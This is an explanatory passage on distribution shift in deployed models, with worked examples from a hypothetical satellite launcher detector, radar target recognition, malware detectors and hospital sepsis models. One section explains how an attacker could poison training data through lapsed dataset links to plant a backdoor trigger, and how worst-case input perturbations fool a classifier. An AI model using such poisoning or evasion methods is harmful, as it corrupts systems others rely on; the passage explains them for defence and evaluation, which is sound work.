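# Distribution shift in deployed AI models, and what poisoning defences and worst-case testing do about it

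## What are distribution shift, data poisoning and worst-case testing?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so it can go wrong because of the examples even when its code is sound. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train a model and the data it receives in use. A shift that develops while the model is in service is called drift. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration or insertion of training data to change how the trained model behaves. In worst-case perturbation testing, a tester searches a stated set of changes to an input for the one that does the most harm, and scores the finished model on that change. Engineers and regulators discuss all of these under words like "robustness" and "resilience", which makes it easy to assume that a remedy for one will help with the others.

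### Training, testing and use

A model that finds missile launchers in overhead images is a hypothetical but realistic example. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the imagery side of Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project, in January 2023. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, Maven's models already detect and identify objects in imagery and video for military users in several locations.

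The developers of the launcher finder start with 10,000 small crops cut from satellite pictures. An analyst has labelled each crop "launcher" or "no launcher". The developers set 2,000 crops aside at random and train the model on the other 8,000. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at a time to lower the value of a loss function, a formula that gives high values for wrong answers and low values for right ones. A large model can come close to memorising its training crops, so a good score on them is little evidence that it can label new ones. The developers therefore test it on the 2,000 crops they set aside. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. After testing, the developers deploy the model, running it on new pictures that nobody has labelled.

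The score itself is an average. Write f for the model, x for an input (here a crop) and y for its correct answer. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be 1 when the model gets the answer wrong and 0 when it gets it right. For n held-out pairs the measured error, which statisticians call the empirical error, is

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

People want to know the expected error, which is the average error over every crop that the same source could supply, including those nobody has collected. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives the conditions under which R̂ is a fair estimate of it. The held-out data must be independent of the model, so no held-out crop may leak into training. The pairs must also be independent draws from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them.

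Suppose the launcher finder gets 87 of its 2,000 held-out crops wrong, an error rate of 4.35%. The standard error is about half a percentage point, so if the conditions hold, the expected error almost certainly lies between 3% and 6%. That is a strong result for a test that takes so little effort, and it explains much of people's trust in held-out scores.

All of it depends on "one and the same distribution", and deployment is where that condition tends to fail. Write P(x, y) for the training distribution, meaning the probability that the source of the training data yields the input x together with the correct answer y. P reflects everything about how the crops came to be in the archive: which satellites took them, over which countries, in which months, and how often a launcher was in view. Write Q(x, y) for the deployment distribution, which is the same kind of probability for the inputs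 the model meets in use. Distribution shift is then simply P ≠ Q. The formal definitions in *Shift Happens* (2021) and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) come to the same thing: a change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers. (There are several types, depending on which part of the joint distribution moves.)

A model f has an expected error on each distribution, R_P(f) on P and R_Q(f) on Q. The held-out test estimates R_P(f), and its result can serve as an estimate of R_Q(f) only if there is a separate reason to think that Q resembles P.

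Some made-up numbers show how far apart they can be. Of the 2,000 held-out crops, 1,900 show desert and 100 show snow. The model errs on 57 of the desert crops (3%) and 30 of the snow crops (30%), which gives the 87 errors, or 4.35% overall. The agency then uses the model in a region where 60% of the crops show snow. If the error rates for each kind of ground stay the same, the overall error is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 30% = 19.2%, more than four times the tested figure. This happens even though the model is unchanged and the test was done correctly. Testing on another 20,000 crops from the same archive would only have made the estimate of R_P(f) more precise.

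A shift need not hurt. By the same arithmetic, the error would have dropped to 3% if the new region had been all desert. P and Q probably differ at least slightly in every real deployment, but the shift hurts only if Q puts more weight on the cases that the model handles badly. According to Princeton's introductory course notes on machine learning, a model's predictions are valid only for data from the distribution behind its training set. This is right about guarantees but too strict as a description of practice, since people regularly use models on somewhat different data and often get useful answers. They have to measure how much accuracy they lose.

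*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, calls computer vision for tracking vehicles, vessels and launchers mature and says the remaining problem is adoption. That may be true of performance on imagery like that in the test sets, but it doesn't show that the models will work as well in a new theatre or with a new sensor. NGA has begun to accredit imagery models under formal evaluation criteria, with a standard model card (a summary sheet for a model), and MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* put the number of accredited models at two. How informative such criteria are depends on how closely the evaluation imagery matches the imagery that comes later.

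### Where each problem enters

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a predictive model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage. Poisoning happens during training. Evasion, the taxonomy's term for changing an input so that a finished model gets it wrong, happens during deployment. Drift also happens during deployment, but the taxonomy excludes it, along with other failures that arise without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy. The taxonomy counts more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024 in its field, which is defined as the study of attackers.

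Start with poisoning. Say the developers took some of their 10,000 crops from a public collection. That is a real way in: NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet that the US National Security Agency wrote with partner agencies at home and abroad, warns that anyone who buys a lapsed web address can swap the pictures that a public dataset still links to. An opponent plants 100 crops of launchers under a tarpaulin with an odd stripe, each with the label "no launcher". One crop in a hundred is now the opponent's, and the developers are no longer training on P. They are training on a mixture,

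(1 − ε) · P + ε · A

where A is the distribution the attacker chose and ε, here 0.01, is the attacker's share. The model may pick up the rule that a striped tarpaulin means "no launcher", which is an example of a backdoor: planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input.

The held-out test is poor at catching this. Because the developers split the collection at random, about 20 of the planted crops land in the held-out set with the same false labels. A model that has learned the opponent's rule gives the false label for all 20, and the test counts those answers as correct. If the developers instead test on clean crops from another archive, none contains the striped tarpaulin, so the score again looks normal.

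Drift can happen without an attacker, for example when winter comes, the agency buys images from a new satellite with a different sensor, or a manufacturer puts the launcher on a new chassis. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) give the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine, so that every new image looks different from those the model was trained on. NSA gives the example of an upstream system that switches from sending miles to sending kilometres. In another of its examples, a merger changes how staff open files, and a model that watches for intruders flags the new behaviour as an attack. NSA describes loss of accuracy through drift as natural and expected, and says it usually begins with small degradations that seem insignificant.

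A model can also cause its own drift. Nolte and colleagues mention film recommendations, which change viewers' tastes and so change the data the system receives next. Similarly, if analysts send satellites back mainly to places where the launcher finder reported a launcher, its future inputs will come mainly from those places, and Q will depend in part on f.

A worst-case perturbation works on one input at a time. The opponent has a crop x that shows a launcher and adds a change δ, perhaps a faint pattern that moves no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255. An analyst sees the same picture as before, and the model answers "no launcher". Vassilev and colleagues cite physical counterparts, among them stop signs that a vision system reads as speed limits and people whose glasses cause a security system to misidentify them. A tester can play the opponent's part. The tester first fixes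 a perturbation set Δ, the list of changes the test allows, then runs a search for the most harmful δ in Δ for each held-out crop and counts how often the model fails. The quantity the test aims at is

R_worst(f) = the average, over (x, y) drawn from P, of the largest ℓ(f(x + δ), y) for any δ in Δ

An ordinary test uses each crop unaltered, while a worst-case test uses the version of each crop that the model handles worst. The crops are still drawn from P, so if the archive is 95% desert, the worst-case test is also 95% desert.

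These boundaries are less clear in military work than in a hospital. Crews hid launchers under netting long before anyone used models to detect them. Netting meant to fool human eyes is another change in Q, while netting with a pattern designed to fool this particular model is an attack. The two may look much alike on the screen.

Data from deployment can also become training data. NSA lists drift as a risk only at the last two stages, deployment and operation, but it lists malicious data at every stage from collection through operation, partly because operators feed new data and user feedback into models already in service. NSA wants that material held to the same security standard as the original training data. When an operator retrains on last month's images, last month's deployment distribution (Q) becomes part of the next training distribution (P), along with anything an opponent managed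 to place among the images.

| | Drift | Data poisoning | Worst-case perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | Nobody acting against the model: seasons, new sensors, changed habits | An opponent who can reach the training data | An opponent who can alter an input, or a tester in that role |
| When it enters | During deployment | Before or during training, and again at each retraining | At the moment of use |
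| What the operator can see | Inputs that look different; lost accuracy only if someone checks the answers | Often nothing, since the held-out score can stay normal | An ordinary-looking input with a wrong answer, if anyone looks |
| Usual remedy | Monitoring, and retraining on recent data | Checks on where data came from, filtering, training methods that limit the pull of a few examples | Worst-case testing, and adversarial training (training on inputs changed in the worst way) |

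### Resilient to what?

Poisoning defences and worst-case tests are often said to make deployed models resilient, which can mean two things. In the narrow sense, the model resists attackers, so planted data does not have its intended effect and small hostile changes to an input do not flip the answer. Testing this means attacking the model and counting how often the attacks succeed. In the broad sense, the model is resilient to change in general, so R_Q(f) stays close to R_P(f) for the kinds of Q that weather, new equipment and time produce. Testing this requires labelled data from after the change and involves no attack.

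Official language makes it easy to slide from the narrow reading to the broad one. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, uses the broad reading when it defines resilient systems as those that can "withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in their environment or use". Yet the same passage lists data poisoning and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) as common security concerns, then adds that security and resilience are related but distinct. "Robustness" is also used in both senses. The 2023 framework defines it as maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances, while Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST two years later, use it to mean the ability to withstand attacks.

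European law separates the readings more clearly, though it also uses one word for both. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the legal text, which applies to high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Paragraph 5 requires it to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, and names poisoning and adversarial examples. Nolte and colleagues match paragraph 4 to research on distribution shift and noise, and paragraph 5 to research on attacks.

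The overlap is partly real. NSA recommends combining the predictions of several models against both poisoning and drift, and its advice on drift includes "robust training". Worst-case testing can also cover accidental changes, because a model that gives the right answer for every change in Δ does so whether an opponent or a noisy sensor caused the change.

The changes in Δ don't include fresh snow on dark ground, which alters most of the pixels in a crop by far more than 8 brightness levels. A launcher finder could therefore pass the test described above without a single error and still miss launchers in January. Even a perfect poisoning filter, one that removed all 100 planted crops and nothing else, would only return the training data to P and give the developers the model they would have had without the opponent. That model's error is 4.35% on crops like those in the archive and 19.2%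 in the snowy region.

By definition, then, neither remedy alone addresses distribution shift in the broad sense. Adversarial training, or limiting the influence of unusual examples, might still change which image features a model relies on, and the new features might happen to be more reliable in snow. The definitions neither rule this out nor make it likely, so only tests on shifted data can show whether it happens.

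## Why does a model lose accuracy when its inputs change?

The launcher finder's error rose from 4.35% to 19.2% because the model did poorly on snow and there was more snow in deployment. We still need to explain why a model does poorly on some inputs, and whether the developers could have calculated the new error rate before deployment. Both answers depend on what changed between the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q.

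### Covariate, label and concept shift

The probability of drawing an input x together with its correct answer y factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

One can sample an image and then find its correct answer, or sample an answer and then an image of that kind. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for tracking shifts in hospital data, defines the standard types of shift by which factor changes.

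In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, when the launcher finder moves to a snowy region, its input crops look different, but the correct label for a crop that shows a launcher is still "launcher".

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. If an army moves most of its launchers out of the area a satellite covers, launchers appear in far fewer image crops, but each one looks the same as before.

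In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. Suppose a company's staff all work in one country, and a model that reviews login records has learned that a login at 3 a.m. from abroad is nearly always an intruder. The company then opens an office on another continent. The same record now usually comes from an employee starting work.

Real changes tend to mix these three kinds of shift. Even pure label shift changes the other factors slightly. When there are fewer launchers, crops that look like launchers become rarer, and an ambiguous crop is less likely to show one. The three names are best read as assumptions about what has stayed fixed, and each assumption allows a different repair.

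Covariate shift can make a model less accurate, even though the correct answer for every input stays the same, because training lowers the average loss over P. If 5% of the training crops show snow, mistakes on snow add little to that average, and if no crop shows snow, training doesn't directly constrain what the model does there. The shift would not harm a model that had learned the true relation for every possible input.

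### The same detector at two target rates

Label shift can make a detector nearly useless without changing anything about how it handles a given image. Take a detector that finds 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other images. Both rates survive a label shift, because each class looks the same as before. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, does not survive it. Here is the arithmetic for 10,000 images:

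| | Targets in half the images | Targets in 1% of the images |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a target | 5,000 | 100 |
| Targets found | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.95% |

At the lower rate, more than five in six alarms are false, but accuracy rises because most images are now easy negatives. A team that tracked only accuracy would think the detector had improved.

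This is the easiest kind of shift to correct if someone knows the new target rate. Suppose the detector gives an image a 95% chance of showing a target, or odds of 19 to 1, and such scores were reliable when half the images had one. If only 1 image in 100 now has a target, the corrected odds are 19 to 99, or about 16%. In intelligence work, though, the number of targets in an area is often what analysts are trying to find out.

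### Shortcut features

In the best case, a detector keeps its 90% and 5% rates when its inputs change, but often these rates get worse. A common reason is that the model learned a shortcut feature, which predicts the answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. All three also work on held-out pictures with the same layout, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. It had learned to go by position, and its accuracy dropped to that of random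 guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes around.

Geirhos and colleagues also recount a medical case. A model that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that appears on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. This was a perfectly good way to lower the training loss. (A natural shortcut of this kind can act much like a planted backdoor.)

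For more than 25 years, researchers have tested military target recognition on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten vehicle types, and deep networks now score about 99% on it. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) reported that networks overfit to the ground clutter around the vehicles, and that MSTAR scores don't reveal this because the clutter in its images is correlated. Shaya (2026) repeated the check with a modern network in a single-author preprint, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* He blacked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

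Shaya then turned to ATRNet-STAR, a newer set with 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of scene. He trained networks on images from two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones:

| What the network could see | Accuracy, training scenes | Accuracy, new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

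Guessing would score 2.5%. The background lowers accuracy in the new scenes, since the network does better when it is hidden. But hiding it recovers only 8 of the 74 lost points, so the shortcut cannot easily explain the whole loss. The 8 points may understate the shortcut's share, because the visible square is 80 pixels a side and the typical vehicle's box is only 45, which leaves much of the ground around the vehicle in view.

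Accuracy also depends on the angle from which a vehicle is seen. Shaya trained networks on images taken from one angle above the horizon, and their accuracy at that angle was 83% to 89%. Average accuracy fell to about 58% when the angle changed by 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

Another of his results bears on intelligence archives, which tend to have many pictures of common vehicles and few of rare ones. When no vehicle type had training images at the test angle, and the nearest training angle was 45 degrees off, accuracy was 22.4%. When most types had images at the test angle, accuracy on the remaining types fell to 9.0%, and the network mistook most of their images for the types it had seen at that angle. Presumably it had learned to use the angle as a clue to the vehicle type.

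Larger models do not fix this problem by default. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, matched Shaya's ordinary network on whole images and beat it by 4 to 6 points when the vehicle was removed, so it had learned to rely even more on the background. It scored 16.8% in the new scenes. Shaya tested only one such model with one training recipe, and a different recipe could change how the two networks rank.

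### Models that tie on the test and differ in use

Shortcuts are only part of the explanation. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that two models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same held-out error. Small chance differences in training then determine which of these models the developers get.

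Their simplest case is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.2 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.6 and D = 2 both grow at 0.1 a day, so they fit the early case counts equally well, and those counts can't show which is right. But under the standard equations, the slower disease has about 15% of the population infected at its peak, and the faster one about 1.5%.

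A neural network has millions of adjustable parameters, and different settings of them can give almost the same accuracy on held-out data, meaning data not used in training, but differ much more when the inputs change. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting values. Their accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's held-out accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered photographs.

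Underspecification explains only part of the lost accuracy. Pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, and the choice of seed moved the result by only a few, so most of the loss was common to every copy. Underspecification mainly makes the loss unpredictable. A team could retrain its launcher finder with a new seed, get the same 4.35% on the held-out crops, and have a model that behaves differently in snow. The experiment probably understates how much copies can differ, since the researchers varied very little between them.

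### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

One might hope that a model would at least signal its trouble through low confidence. A typical classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into percentages:

confidence in class k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

The percentages always add up to 100, so unless the developers add a class for "none of these", the formula divides the full 100% among the known classes. It uses only the gaps between scores and has no term for how familiar the input is. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence and a gap of 6 gives 99.8%. In the simplest models, each score is a weighted sum of features, so the same extreme feature value that puts an input far outside the training data can also produce a huge gap.

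Shortcuts make this worse, because the shortcut feature can be present at full strength when the object is absent. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

Developers can calibrate a model, which means adjusting it so that, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. But they do this on data from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues compared two copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' calibration was nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data but differed markedly on a fifth type, absent from that data, so at least one copy's confidence must have been misleading on that camera.

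A US Air Force test from 2021 is the best-known military case. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program was trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but confident that it was right 90% of the time. These were rough figures from a talk, and they don't show how the testers measured confidence, but the pattern fits the formula. Fernández-Narro and colleagues call such cases silent failures, because the system keeps making predictions without giving any warning.

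Confidence scores still carry some information after a shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that use these scores to estimate a deployed model's accuracy. The methods fit the relationship between confidence and accuracy on older, labelled data, so they depend on that relationship holding after the shift.

### A limit on how bad it can get

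Can developers calculate the error on Q before they have any labels from Q? The classic answer is an upper limit that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for models that choose between two answers. In the notation used for the launcher finder, it is

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

R_P(f) is the error on the training distribution, which the held-out test estimates.

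The divergence d(P, Q) measures how different the inputs are, as far as this kind of model is concerned. Let H be the set of models that the training procedure could have produced. Take any two of them and measure how often they disagree with each other on inputs from P, then on inputs from Q. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs, is ½ d(P, Q). Two models can disagree on an image that nobody has labelled, so developers can estimate this term from raw deployment images. In practice they approximate it by training a classifier to tell archive images from deployment images; the better it does, the larger the divergence. (With a finite number of images the limit needs a further allowance for sampling error.)

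The last term, λ, is the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) over all models h in H. It is small if some model could do well on both P and Q. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that moves to a new user. Each user gets a different mix of mail, but people mostly agree on what spam is, so a filter that works well for both users probably exists. If they disagreed, λ would be large, and more training on the old user's mail would not reduce it.

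Since λ includes an error on Q, nobody can estimate it without correct answers from Q. Two worlds could have the same archive and the same unlabelled deployment images, yet the model's answers in deployment could all be right in one world and all wrong in the other. The developers would see the same data in both, so they could not work out from it which world they were in. They have to assume that λ is small, and concept shift breaks that assumption.

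Even when λ is small, the limit can be too loose to use. Suppose H contains two models that agree on every desert crop and disagree on every snow crop. They would disagree on 5% of the launcher finder's archive and 60% of the crops from the snowy region, a gap of 55 points. The limit would then be 4.35% + 55% + λ, or more than 59%, while the true error was 19.2%.

The formula nonetheless inspired methods that try to shrink the divergence by training a network to produce similar internal features for both domains. This can backfire, because the best joint error, λ, also depends on the features. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier observation that λ was much higher with the features of one such network than with those of an ordinary pretrained network. This can happen under label shift. Suppose half the archive images contain a target but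 only 1% of the deployment images do. If the features have the same distribution in both places, any model built on them must flag the same share of images in both. Its two error rates then add up to at least 49%, so λ is at least 49% even though the divergence is zero.

### Importance weighting and its blind spot

Stronger assumptions allow an actual estimate instead of a limit. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed a correction for covariate shift that is now known as importance weighting. Each labelled example gets a weight equal to how much more common its input is in deployment than in training:

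w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

For the launcher finder, a snow crop gets a weight of 60/5 = 12 and a desert crop gets 40/95, or about 0.42. With the 57 desert errors and 30 snow errors from the held-out test, the weighted error is (57 × 0.42 + 30 × 12) / 2,000 = 19.2%. This equals the error in the new region, but computing it requires no labels from there. Developers can use the same weights in the training loss, so that mistakes on snow count twelve times as much as before and the model improves on the conditions in the new region.

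Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. Nearly all of that 19.2% comes from 30 errors on just 100 snow crops, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 25%. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes Shimodaira's remedy, which is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half reduces the weight of 12 to about 3.5. This makes the estimate steadier but moves it closer to the uncorrected one.

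The weighted estimate goes from noisy to wrong when deployment contains inputs that training never covered. Suppose the archive had no snow. The weight for snow would be 60% divided by zero, but it is never computed because there are no snow crops to apply it to. Each desert crop gets a weight of 0.4, so the estimated error is 0.4 × 3% = 1.2%. The true error would be at least 19.2% if the model did no better on snow than before. Rescaling the weights to average one raises the estimate only to 3%, the error on desert alone.

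In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved that, with correct weights, the weighted loss equals the true deployment loss if the training data cover everything that occurs in deployment. If the coverage is incomplete, the weighted loss is too low for every model, as long as the loss function never reaches zero. Fang and colleagues argue that incomplete coverage is now the more common situation. Their method takes a small set of labelled deployment examples, uses those that resemble the training data to set the weights, and adds the rest directly to the training data. This worked in their experiments, but it needs deployment labels, which importance weighting was supposed to do without.

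Importance weighting also gives inaccurate estimates when the relation between the recorded input and the answer has changed. Leest and colleagues show this with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. When they simulated a real fall in listening, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score (a measure that combines precision with the share of cancellations found) to within 0.01 on average, while an estimate that assumed no change was off by 0.12. They then simulated a fault in the data pipeline that set the recorded activity of half the customers to zero. The records again showed a fall in listening, but many of the customers recorded as inactive were no more likely to cancel than before. Importance weighting was off by 0.16 in this case, compared with 0.09 for the estimate that assumed no change.

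An intrusion detector would have the same problem if its log collector dropped half the records. The network would look quieter in the logs, and the weights would be the same whether the staff had gone on holiday or the collector had broken.

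## How much accuracy do deployed models lose, and how fast?

In the US Air Force test, the missile-recognition program was right only about 25% of the time on data from a new sensor. Defense One reported this in December 2021, based on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then an assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence. The Air Force published no data. In the reported remarks, Simpson didn't say how many images were used, how accurate the program was with the first sensor, or whether the 25% was the share of missiles it found or the share of its alarms that were correct. The viewing angle and the number of missiles both changed with the new sensor, so the test can't show which change lowered the accuracy.

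Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25% in real conditions, but Simpson was describing a test on data from a second sensor. A fall of that size is still believable, because the accuracy of Shaya's radar networks, for which there are full figures, fell to a similar level when the viewing angle changed by 45 degrees.

Simpson blamed the training data, and there is reason to expect more cases like his. As Defense One points out, armed forces may have plenty of drone or satellite imagery but very little of anything else, and Russian or Chinese missiles are harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians.

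### How fast malware detectors age

Cyber defence has much better evidence on speed, because malware samples carry dates and antivirus companies eventually settle on labels for them. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Air Force, examined datasets for two tasks, spotting network intrusions and identifying malware. It found distribution shift in both and concluded that this shift can significantly limit how well AI performs these tasks.

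Its main recommendation is a dataset segmentation test for every AI-based security system. The team divides dated records into segments, trains the model on the older ones and measures how fast its score falls on the newer ones. This data decay rate lets the team estimate the system's shelf life, the time until it needs complete retraining. If a hypothetical detector finds 96% of intrusions just after training, loses 2 points a month and is useful only above 80%, its shelf life is eight months. The estimate assumes that future changes will come at the same pace as past ones, so a new family of malware could make it wrong within a week.

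Steier and colleagues also point out that if only recent data are useful, there are fewer data to train on, which limits how good the model can be even on its first day. Ten years of archived data may be little more useful than the last year alone.

A team that ignores dates when it splits its data will not see any of this. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, started from a puzzle: published F1 scores for Android malware detection went as high as 0.99 out of a possible 1, which would make it a nearly solved problem. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and rebuilt or reran two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. The usual way to test such detectors is to cut the whole collection into ten random parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has had its turn. Pendlebury and colleagues compared this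 with splits that respect time:

| How they split the apps | Drebin, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of close relatives, so a random split puts a relative of nearly every test sample into the training set. A detector in use, however, keeps encountering families that didn't exist when its developers trained it. Some of the fall may instead be due to less training data, since the time-ordered split trains on a single year of apps and the random split on nine-tenths of three years.

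A high share of malware in the test set can hide a detector's loss of accuracy over time. When the researchers raised the share to 90% in both training and testing, the time-ordered scores rose to 0.94 for Drebin and 0.96 for MaMaDroid, but a program that called every app malware would score 0.95 on the same test. The estimates that Pendlebury and colleagues gathered put malware at only 6% to 19% of Android apps.

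Training on older apps and testing on newer ones also changed which detector came out best. The study added a third detector, a neural network, and averaged each detector's monthly F1 over the 24-month test. The network scored 0.64, Drebin 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. The random split had put Drebin and the network about level. In the test on newer apps, Drebin did better for the first few months, so the right choice depends on how long a team plans to run its detector without retraining. MaMaDroid had the best published scores of the three but did by far the worst in this test.

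Later work on malware supports the general pattern. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found the same kinds of bias with 259,230 apps over five years, and added case studies on Windows programs and PDF files. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) again found that accuracy on Android apps fell as the gap between training and test dates grew. Outside security, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) examined four standard kinds of model on data from hospital operations, transport, finance and weather. It called the decline after the last training "aging" and described several patterns of decline, so a single decay rate may fit some systems badly.

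Malware detectors can also lose accuracy on their first day of deployment. Developers commonly train them on the behaviour of programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspect files, and then install them on people's own computers. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) estimated their performance on those computers at about 20% in one scenario and 50% in another. It attributes the gap only partly to distribution shift, and also to wrong labels and spurious features. The fixes it tried brought relative gains of 5% to 30%, and it concludes that training on data from real computers is the most promising approach.

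### The same model at different hospitals

The software company Epic's patient-record system includes a model that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. How well the model works depends on where it is used, even though its first version was a fixed formula with the same coefficients everywhere. Outside researchers measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that their results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

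In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes as locally trained. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed it through 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. That is a clear improvement on paper. It isn't a clean comparison, though, because the hospitals differed and studies of such models also differ in how they define sepsis and count predictions. Even the new version varied a lot between institutions, raised many alerts, and was right in only a low share of them. (Sepsis is uncommon among hospital patients, so this is the problem of the detector at the 1% target rate again.)

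*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) gives a more controlled example with a newer type of model. Guan and Zhou took PathGen-CLIP, which was trained on 1.6 million pathology images with matching text, and used it without modification to classify tissue images from five hospitals as tumour or normal. Three hospitals that share a type of scanner served as the baseline. The AUC was about 0.25 below the baseline at the fourth hospital, which uses a different scanner, and 0.03 to 0.05 above it at the fifth, which uses a third type.

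The size of the change in the images doesn't explain this. By one measure, the fifth hospital's images were about twice as far from the baseline as the fourth's, and input-drift tests flagged both. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each hospital and got the same result every time. But each hospital's batches came from one pool, so the evidence is strong for these two hospitals and weak for hospitals in general.

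### Pictures from the air

Losses can be much smaller when the task is easy. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three networks to recognise types of scene in aerial pictures and tested them on two other collections, AID and UC Merced, keeping only the scene types that each pair of collections had in common. Different teams had assembled the collections, using different cameras and covering different places.

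| Network | Held-out test → AID | Held-out test → UC Merced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% → 88.2% | 98.2% → 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% → 91.0% | 98.4% → 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% → 93.3% | 98.8% → 91.5% |

A loss of 5 to 14 points is much smaller than the 74 points that Shaya's radar network lost in new scenes, but telling a beach from a forest is also much easier than telling 40 vehicles apart by radar. Even the best network, a vision transformer (ViT), made about three times as many errors on AID as on its own test, and about seven times as many on UC Merced. The collections differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show whether geography, season or sensor caused the loss.

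### When users change what they ask

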